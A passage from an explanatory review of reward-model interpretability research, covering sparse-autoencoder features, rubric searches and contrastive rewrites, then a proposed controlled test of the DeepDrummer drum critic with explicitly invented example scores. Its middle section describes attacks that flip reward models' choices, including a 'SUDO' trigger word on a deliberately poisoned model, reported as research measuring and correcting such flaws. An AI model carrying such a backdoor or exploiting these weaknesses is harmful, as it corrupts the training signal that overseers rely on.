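Switching off the relevant features usually removed only part of the effect. The researchers did not estimate what share of the score differences they had explained overall, and features for film titles and famous people led to no successful exploits. These early results showed that features could affect a preference model's score, but did not come close to fully explaining it.

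The penalty on web addresses probably came from the ratings. In the training data, 1,139 pairs had a web address in only one answer, and raters rejected that answer 83% of the time. They may have objected to invented links rather than to links in general.

### Choices that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features behind a different failure, where a reward model reverses its choice after changes that should not matter. It tests three kinds of change:

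- **Paraphrase.** A program finds the five words in each answer that affect the score difference most, and GPT-4o rewrites them without changing the meaning. This repeats up to 15 times, until the choice flips.
- **Added phrases.** The better answer gets a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one gets a note that it is helpful and safe.
- **Trigger word.** The word "SUDO" goes before the answer. This targets a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data.

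The tests used only pairs that the reward model had originally judged correctly. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing flipped 41% of a recent Skywork model's correct choices, and added phrases flipped 36%. The trigger word flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's choices.

The definition assumes that people would still prefer the same answer. That is likely for a faithful paraphrase, but less certain when an answer ends with a warning that it contains unreliable information, because a reader might reasonably take the warning seriously. Showing people the altered pairs would settle this.

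The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features and then a classifier to distinguish the flipped pairs from the originals. For paraphrases on the Skywork model, the classifier was 94.6% accurate with the sparse features but only 50.9% with the raw activity. The autoencoder computes its features from the same activity, so it cannot have added information. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers averaged the raw activity over all the words in an answer, which can hide a brief pattern, whereas the encoder extracted features from each word before the averaging.

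The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. The classifier's accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead. A better control would include paraphrases that did not flip the choice.

### Correcting the score without retraining the reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries two corrections that leave the reward model's parameters alone. One suppresses the 200 features whose activity rises most after the changes. The other trains a small add-on that computes an adjustment from all the features and adds it to the score. The table gives the share of flipped pairs that each method corrected, followed by the share of original pairs that it still got right:

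| Reward model | Change | Suppressing features | Learned adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Paraphrase | 29.5% / 85.8% | 20.5% / 93.8% |
| Skywork | Added phrases | 25.2% / 83.9% | 81.3% / 96.1% |
| Poisoned | Paraphrase | 35.4% / 84.8% | 26.6% / 98.1% |
| Poisoned | Added phrases | 50.4% / 82.5% | 92.0% / 95.6% |
| Poisoned | Trigger word | 95.1% / 95.6% | 21.3% / 97.7% |

The results for the trigger word are the best evidence that particular features caused the flips. Suppressing the selected features corrected 95.1% of those pairs, compared with 14.1% for 200 randomly chosen features. For added phrases, suppressing the selected features corrected 50.4% of pairs, compared with 27.0% for the random ones.

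For paraphrases, random features did about as well (34.8% against 35.4%), so the selected features do not seem to explain those flips. The rewriting stopped as soon as the choice flipped, which probably left many pairs almost tied. A small disturbance of any kind could then flip some of them back.

Suppressing features can also reduce a reward model's general accuracy. It lowered another Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to about 60%. The method passes the model's activity through the autoencoder, which was trained only on Anthropic's chat data, so much of the drop could come from poor reconstruction of other material. The learned adjustment, which works from the original score, left accuracy at 83.0%.

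### Building the score from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the features the only input to the score. They keep the first half of a Llama model's layers, attach an encoder that they have already trained on ordinary text, and compute

score = Σ w_i z_i,

where z_i is the activity of feature i and w_i is a weight learned from preference pairs. Their largest model has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. Every score therefore splits into at most 192 contributions, and no later layers can cancel them.

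GPT-4o named the features from examples, and some names are doubtful. It called one feature "Ethical considerations", but one of the three published examples is a chatbot's offer to answer further questions. The feature may partly reward polite closing lines, which would be much less reassuring than rewarding attention to ethics.

Preference training may also change what a feature means. Zhang and colleagues freeze the encoder but keep training the layers below it, and those layers can learn to send new information through an existing feature. They name the features once this training is finished, so the names describe the final model, but nothing in the training ensures that each feature has only one meaning.

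To test whether they could control the scores, the researchers increased the weight of a feature that was often active in safe answers. Scores for safe answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. Under the scoring formula, the weight always affects the score when the feature is active, so the useful finding is that the feature was active mainly where they expected.

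The design does not seem to reduce accuracy. The largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model with more parameters. With a random encoder of the same size, it scored 68.4, so the autoencoder's features helped. The newer Skywork model from the instability experiments does better in all six of the benchmark's categories, but differences in training data could explain this.

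### Searching for a written rubric

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, OpenAI's Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model's choices without looking inside the network. They search for a rubric, a written set of marking criteria, that would lead to the same choices. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and another uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers. They train the first model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for rubrics that bring the judge's probabilities closer to the reward model's.

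They applied this to two reward models, one trained on ratings from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on ratings from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first group's rubric put relevance and usable content above accuracy, and included a preference for answers that accept the user's premise. The experts' rubric emphasised accuracy, exact compliance with instructions, and short refusals. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so some of these differences may not come from the raters themselves.

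On new pairs, a judge using the rubrics for ordinary users agreed with the reward model about 76% of the time. A capable judge told only to pick the better answer would also agree fairly often, so only the improvement over that rate can be attributed to the rubrics.

Agreement does not show that the reward model uses the criteria either. Suppose the reward model only counts words, while the judge follows a rubric that rewards useful detail. If the longer answer has more useful detail in 76% of pairs, the two will agree 76% of the time even though they use different criteria. Padding answers with useless words would reveal the difference, because it would raise the reward model's score but not the judge's.

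### Rewriting an answer along one attribute

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) edit answers to find out which properties affect a reward model's choice between them. They list 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in an answer and rewrites around them, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better. If the reward model's choice flips, they count the attribute as strongly relevant to that choice.

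In tests of three small reward models, at least one rewrite of each answer flipped the choice in 80% of comparisons from a helpfulness dataset. The share was 69% for a harmlessness dataset and 33% for a dataset with much longer answers. A flip also depends on how close the two original scores were, so a model with small score differences can seem sensitive to everything.

In one example, two reward models both preferred an answer that declined to identify the owner of a phone number, but apparently for different reasons. One reversed its choice when the answer became less sensitive, informative, appropriate, relevant or assertive. The other reversed its choice only when the answer became less sensitive or informative. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model was responding more to the privacy risk. Their conclusion is more plausible because that model was the only one of the three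 trained on the harmlessness data.

The rewriting can change more than the intended attribute, since a less helpful answer may also be shorter. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It adds the suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, and accepts an explanation only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. It then uses the results to train a language model to propose better explanations.

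Their best version predicted 91.6% of one reward model's choices, but only 48.4% of its explanations passed both tests. Across three reward models, 19% to 23% of the explanations from Jiang and colleagues' method passed. If a rise or fall of any size counts, random score changes would pass both tests about 25% of the time. Many explanations therefore fit a reward model's choices without identifying what caused them, although some may fail only because the rewriting was clumsy.

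### Sparse features in music

These experiments all used language models. Li, Liu and Wang's preference model is a close counterpart for music, but its sparse features came from the activity of a music generator rather than a preference model.

Researchers could test whether MuQ-Eval uses the beat by training an autoencoder on its encoder's output, finding features that follow the beat, and switching them off before the head computes the score. They should compare the effect with that of switching off random features of similar strength. They would also need to play the model equally loud drum hits at irregular times, to check that the beat features don't just respond to loud hits.

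## A controlled test of the drum critic

DeepDrummer builds every loop from a pattern and four sounds, so an experimenter can change either one without changing the other. Few recordings of real music allow this. Nobody seems to have run such a test on DeepDrummer's critic. The experiment below is a proposal, and all the critic scores and like rates in its examples are invented. The experimenter would play every pattern on every drum kit, shuffle the steps of the patterns, train a second critic that cannot detect timing for comparison, and have people rate the same loops.

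### Every pattern on every kit

Suppose an experimenter takes 50 patterns and 50 kits of four sounds, renders all 2,500 combinations, and scores them with one listener's critic. The critic outputs probabilities, which compress differences near 0 and 1, so it is better to convert each output f to log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)). For example, a better pattern might add 2 to the log-odds of two loops, raising the one with harsh sounds from a probability of 0.27 to 0.73 but the one with pleasant sounds only from 0.95 to 0.99.

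The score of pattern i on kit j then splits into four parts:

s_ij = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij.

Here m is the average of all the scores. The pattern effect a_i is pattern i's average over all kits, minus m. The kit effect b_j is kit j's average over all patterns, minus m. The interaction c_ij is whatever remains. When every pattern meets every kit, the variance splits exactly as well:

mean of (s_ij − m)² = mean of a_i² + mean of b_j² + mean of c_ij².

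Two patterns and two kits are enough to show the calculation. Assume that both patterns have the same number of hits.

| Critic | Pattern | Pleasant kit | Harsh kit | Pattern's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only filters sounds | Steady | 2.1 | −1.8 | 0.15 |
| Only filters sounds | Muddled | 2.0 | −2.3 | −0.15 |
| Uses rhythm | Steady | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Uses rhythm | Muddled | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

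For the critic that uses rhythm, m is 0, the pattern effects are 1.5 and −1.5, and the kit effects are 1 and −1. These effects alone would give the steady pattern a score of 2.5 on the pleasant kit. Its actual score is 3.0, so the interaction there is 0.5, and it has the same size in the other three cells. The mean squares are 2.25 for pattern, 1 for kit and 0.25 for interaction, which add up to 3.5. Dividing by the total gives the variance shares:

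| Critic | Pattern | Kit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only filters sounds | 0.5% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Uses rhythm | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |

An interaction means that a pattern's effect depends on the sounds used to play it. Some interaction is reasonable, since some sounds make a beat easier to hear than others.

The shares also depend on which kits and patterns the experimenter picks. If the harsh kit were only slightly harsher than the pleasant one, the kit's share would be much smaller for the same critic. This problem also arises with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, which *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) used to test which of the two a network follows. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) varied how much of each picture the texture filled, and the network's preference for texture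 rose linearly with that amount. DeepDrummer's generator should therefore choose the patterns and kits at random, so that the shares at least describe the loops the critic normally scores.

The shape-and-texture pictures have another weakness, which the crossed design partly avoids. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that a conflict between cues shows which one a network relies on more, but the network may still rely heavily on the other. When they weakened one cue at a time, a standard network kept 80% of its accuracy without most of the texture, but only 28% when they broke up the local shapes. Crossing patterns with kits produces loops in which rhythm and sound agree and others in which they conflict, so it can measure a weak effect of rhythm even when sound has a strong effect.

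### Shuffling the 16 steps

Random patterns differ in their number of hits, so a large pattern share does not prove that a critic uses timing. Suppose a critic subtracts 0.5 for every harsh hit and ignores everything else. On a harsh kit, it would score a pattern with 12 hits at −6 and one with 3 hits at −1.5. On a pleasant kit, it would score both at 0. The variance shares would be 21% for pattern, 58% for kit and 21% for interaction. Pattern and interaction would therefore account for 42% of the variance, even though moving the hits around would not change any score.

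Shuffling the 16 columns of the grid removes this confusion. If a pattern has kicks on steps 1, 5, 9 and 13 and snares on 5 and 13, the shuffled version might have kicks on 2, 3, 9 and 16 and snares on 3 and 16. Each drum keeps its number of hits, and the same drums still sound together, so busyness and the average spectrum stay nearly fixed while the rhythm changes.

The software renders the shuffled grid from scratch, so it avoids the abrupt joins that can occur when researchers cut up finished recordings, as Li and colleagues did. Each drum sound also keeps its natural attack and decay, which it would lose if the recording were played backwards, as in Kim and colleagues' test of TuneJury. The generator fills its grid at random, so it could have produced the shuffled loop itself. A change in the score is therefore hard to attribute to strange input.

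For the same reason, shuffling random patterns should not lower their average score, just as reshuffling a shuffled deck does not make it more random. The useful measure is how much the score varies between shuffles. The experimenter could make 99 shuffles of each pattern, score all 100 versions on the same kit, and divide the average variance within each set of 100 by the variance across all the loops. If the variance is 0.1 within sets and 4 overall, arrangement accounts for 2.5% of the variance in scores.

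A critic's scores could depend on arrangement without being higher for good rhythms. To test for that, a drummer could write 20 grooves for the grid, and the experimenter could rank each by the critic's score among 99 shuffles of itself. If the critic doesn't tend to score grooves higher than their shuffles, each has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, so about one of the 20 should. Twelve in the top five would be strong evidence that it does score grooves higher. Loops from the critic's own search would not work for this test, because the search may have picked them for arrangements that the critic happens to score highly. They would then beat their shuffles even if no listener could hear why.

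A useful control is to move every hit later by the same number of steps, wrapping hits that pass the end back to the start. In a repeating loop, this preserves the gaps between hits, so people would probably hear much the same rhythm. If this shift changes the score as much as a full shuffle does, the critic is responding to where the hits fall in the recording rather than to the gaps between them.

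Shuffling the hits slightly changes the average spectrum, because many drum sounds ring for longer than one step. Suppose a drum rings for a quarter of a second, or two steps. Four hits on steps 1, 5, 9 and 13 fill eight of the 16 steps with sound, but the same hits on steps 1 to 4 fill only five. MFCCs use the logarithm of the energy, so a silent frame and a doubly loud one do not have the same average as two ordinary frames. A critic that used only the average could therefore distinguish the two versions. This matters most for the drummer's grooves, which tend to space their hits more evenly than random shuffles do.

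Trimming every sound to an eighth of a second, with a short fade, would remove nearly all of the leak. But it would also make the sounds less like those the critic learned from, so running the test both with and without trimming would be worthwhile. Another option is to make many shuffles and keep those whose average MFCCs are closest to the original's. *Known Music, Unknown Response* (2026) uses a similar control with a model that predicts how a listener's excitement changes during a song. It replaces the right moment of the song with the most similar-sounding moment at least five seconds away.

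The remaining leak is easy to measure, whichever method the experimenter chooses. Burgert and colleagues measured it for pictures they had cut into a six-by-six grid and shuffled. Their measure of texture did not change, while their measure of shape fell to 18% of its original value.

### A rival critic that cannot use timing

The crossed and shuffled loops show what the critic responds to, but not how much timing helps it predict taste. One can measure this by comparing the critic with a second model trained on the same 80 ratings but given only the MFCCs averaged over each loop.

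Such averages mostly describe the sounds. *The Rhythm In Anything* (2025) presents a generator that takes a rhythm from one recording, such as beatboxing, and drum sounds from another. In a comparison of average MFCCs, the output of the generator's main version had a similarity of 0.96 to the recording that supplied the sounds and 0.85 to the one that supplied the rhythm, which was no higher than its similarity to random drum recordings (0.87). This is only a rough check, because beatboxing doesn't sound like a drum kit anyway, but it gives no sign that the averages captured the shared rhythm.

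The test should use only the 750 ratings (30 per person) of loops supplied by the untrained critic. The trained critic gave 0.95 or more to every loop it supplied for the second phase of the trial, so it can hardly rank them, and comparing it with a rival on those loops would be unfair. Neither model has this handicap on the untrained critic's loops.

People liked about 37% of those loops, so a model that always predicted "dislike" would be right 63% of the time. ROC-AUC avoids this problem. For each person, it is the share of pairs of one liked and one disliked loop in which the critic scores the liked loop higher. Averaged over 25 people, it would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the margin for the difference between two critics would probably be similar. The released data could therefore show a large advantage for the full critic but not a small one.

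Even if the full critic did better, timing might not be the reason. Frames in order also show how each sound starts and fades, which an average hides. A better comparison model would be the same network trained on the rated loops, with each loop's steps shuffled at random every time it is used. It could learn everything about the sounds and the number of hits, but nothing consistent about rhythm.

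*Dissonance Spectrum explicitly models perceptual frequency interactions for better music understanding* (2026) includes a related test, in which music models receive extra information about dissonance over time. Shuffling this information lowered the score only from 0.9015 to 0.8997 on one measure and from 0.6589 to 0.6550 on another. The models' performance depended very little on the order of these features, though the rest of their input was not shuffled.

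A tie between the critic and its rival would be harder to interpret. The ratings might contain no information about rhythm, or 80 of them might be too few for a network to find it. To help distinguish these explanations, the experimenter could simulate a listener with a program that gives a loop a good rating only if it has hits on at least three of steps 1, 5, 9 and 13, then train a new critic on 80 of the program's ratings. If shuffling has no effect on that critic either, the design probably can't learn rhythm from so few ratings, even when the ratings depend on it.

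### What listeners would add

None of these tests shows how much a critic *should* respond to rhythm. Psychologists already use crossed designs to measure how much rhythm matters to people, in studies of groove, the pleasurable urge to move to music. *The sensation of groove* (Matthews, Witek and colleagues, 2019) combined rhythms at three levels of syncopation (notes placed off the main beats) with piano chords at three levels of dissonance. The 201 listeners got the most pleasure from moderate syncopation, and harsh chords weakened the effect of the rhythm. *The pleasurable urge to move to music* also found that rhythm, chords and their interaction affected pleasure in 148 listeners.

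*A brief and efficient stimulus set to create the inverted U-shaped relationship* (Stupacher, Wrede and Vuust, 2022) reports similar results with only nine of the loops and 169 people. Rhythm explained 46% of the variance in groove ratings, the chord 7% and their interaction 1%. The rest came from differences between people and inconsistency in their ratings. A fixed critic has no such variation, so a fair comparison would use only the explained variance, of which rhythm accounts for 85%, the chord 13% and the interaction 2%.

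A drum critic is unlikely to reach 85%. Stupacher and colleagues used rhythms that differ greatly in syncopation, and none of their loops contained a screech. Ordinary drum patterns differ much less. *Groove in drum patterns* (Senn, Kilchenmann and colleagues, 2018) collected 8,329 ratings of 248 patterns from popular songs, and syncopation and the density of hits each explained only about 1% of the variance. *Null effect of perceived drum pattern complexity on the experience of groove* (Senn, Hoesl and colleagues, 2024) found no effect of complexity across 40 patterns. People do notice bad timing, though. In *Rhythmic Density Affects Listeners' Emotional Response to Microtiming*, groove ratings fell as the researchers moved the snare hits further from their proper places.

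So the listeners have to rate the same loops as the critic. They should also answer DeepDrummer's question, whether they like the loop, because groove and liking can differ. *Is happier music groovier?* found that people liked drum breaks less without chords than with them, even though the drums alone were already groovy.

A reasonable plan would use 32 new listeners. Each would first train a critic with 80 ratings, as in the original trial, and then rate 80 more loops, based on 80 grooves that a drummer had written. Each groove would have four versions, with the pattern either as written or shuffled and the kit either pleasant or harsh. Using several kits of each kind would keep the result from depending on one odd sound. Each person would hear only one version of each groove, so nobody could recognise it from another version. Burgert and colleagues took the same precaution with their pictures.

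Listeners should also have to hear the whole loop before they answer, as Matthews and colleagues required but DeepDrummer did not. At nine seconds per loop, 80 full playbacks take 12 minutes.

### How many ratings the test needs

If people like a share p of the loops as written and a share q of the shuffled ones, the standard formula for the number of ratings of each kind is

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

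This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Liked as written | Liked after shuffling | Ratings needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 34% | about 190 |
| 54% | 44% | about 780 |
| 54% | 49% | about 3,100 |

The 32 listeners would provide 2,560 ratings, enough to detect a drop of about 5.5 points after shuffling. Detecting an interaction of that size would take four times as many ratings, because an interaction is a difference between two differences. With 2,560 ratings, an interaction would be detectable only if the drop were about 11 points larger on one type of kit than on the other.

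The formula treats all ratings as independent, but they aren't. Some people click "like" more often than others, but each person rates both kinds of loop, so this mostly cancels out. Some grooves are also better than others, or get worse when shuffled by a larger amount, so 80 grooves are better than eight with ten times as many ratings each. Matthews and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between both people and grooves, and the same approach would work here.

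The plan would not show whether any one critic matches its own listener. With 80 ratings from one person, only a drop of about 31 points or more would be detectable. Detecting a 10-point drop would take that person almost two hours of continuous listening, by which time their taste in drum loops may have changed. A sliding scale would give more information per rating than a like or dislike, so it would be worth adding as a second question.

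### Comparing the critics with their listeners

The critics are overconfident, so a drop in their scores can't be compared directly with a drop in the listeners' ratings. But the ratio of the effect of shuffling to the effect of changing the kit can be compared between critics and listeners. Suppose listeners like 55% of the loops as written and 45% of the shuffled ones, and 60% of the loops on pleasant kits and 40% on harsh ones. In log-odds, the gaps are 0.40 and 0.81, so shuffling affects their ratings about half as much as the kit does. If the critics' gaps are 0.2 and 4, shuffling affects their scores only a twentieth as much as the kit does, so they greatly underweight rhythm.

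| Critics' scores after shuffling | Listeners' ratings after shuffling | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly change | Hardly change | The critics ignore rhythm, and so do their listeners, at least in these loops |
| Hardly change | Fall | The critics missed something that their listeners care about |
| Fall | Fall | The critics learned something about rhythm |
| Change a lot | Hardly change | The critics respond to a detail of timing that does not matter to listeners |

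Only the result in the second row would confirm the suspicion that the critics merely filter out unpleasant sounds when their listeners wanted more. Even then, only a test with the simulated listener could show whether the critic's design or the ratings were at fault. If a critic can learn a simple rhythmic rule from 80 simulated ratings but not from 80 human ones, then probably either the human ratings were too noisy or harsh sounds determined most of them regardless of rhythm.

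The third row needs a further check, because the shuffles that lower the critics' scores could be different from the ones listeners dislike. The experimenter can test whether the grooves whose critic scores fall the most also lose the most likes. With about eight listeners for each version of a groove, this test would detect only a fairly strong relationship.

### What is possible with the released material

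The tests with crossed loops, shuffling and the rival critic need no new listeners, because Alain and colleagues released the 340 drum sounds, the rated loops, and each person's critic from before and after training. Scoring every combination of 50 patterns and 50 kits with all 25 trained critics would produce 62,500 scores, which requires little computation for networks this small. The experimenter should calculate the variance shares separately for each critic, since averaging the scores first would hide individual preferences about rhythm.

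The main practical obstacle is that the code and data are old. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code uses the PyTorch library and has a licence that allows anyone to modify it. It hasn't been updated for years, so it may need an old version of PyTorch or some repairs. Alain and colleagues shared the data as a 2.5-gigabyte download on Google Drive, which is less dependable than a permanent archive. If the loops and ratings were still available but the trained critics were not, someone could train new critics on each person's 80 ratings. These would differ from the originals, which kept training while the person listened, but they would be close enough to show whether a critic of this kind picks up rhythm.
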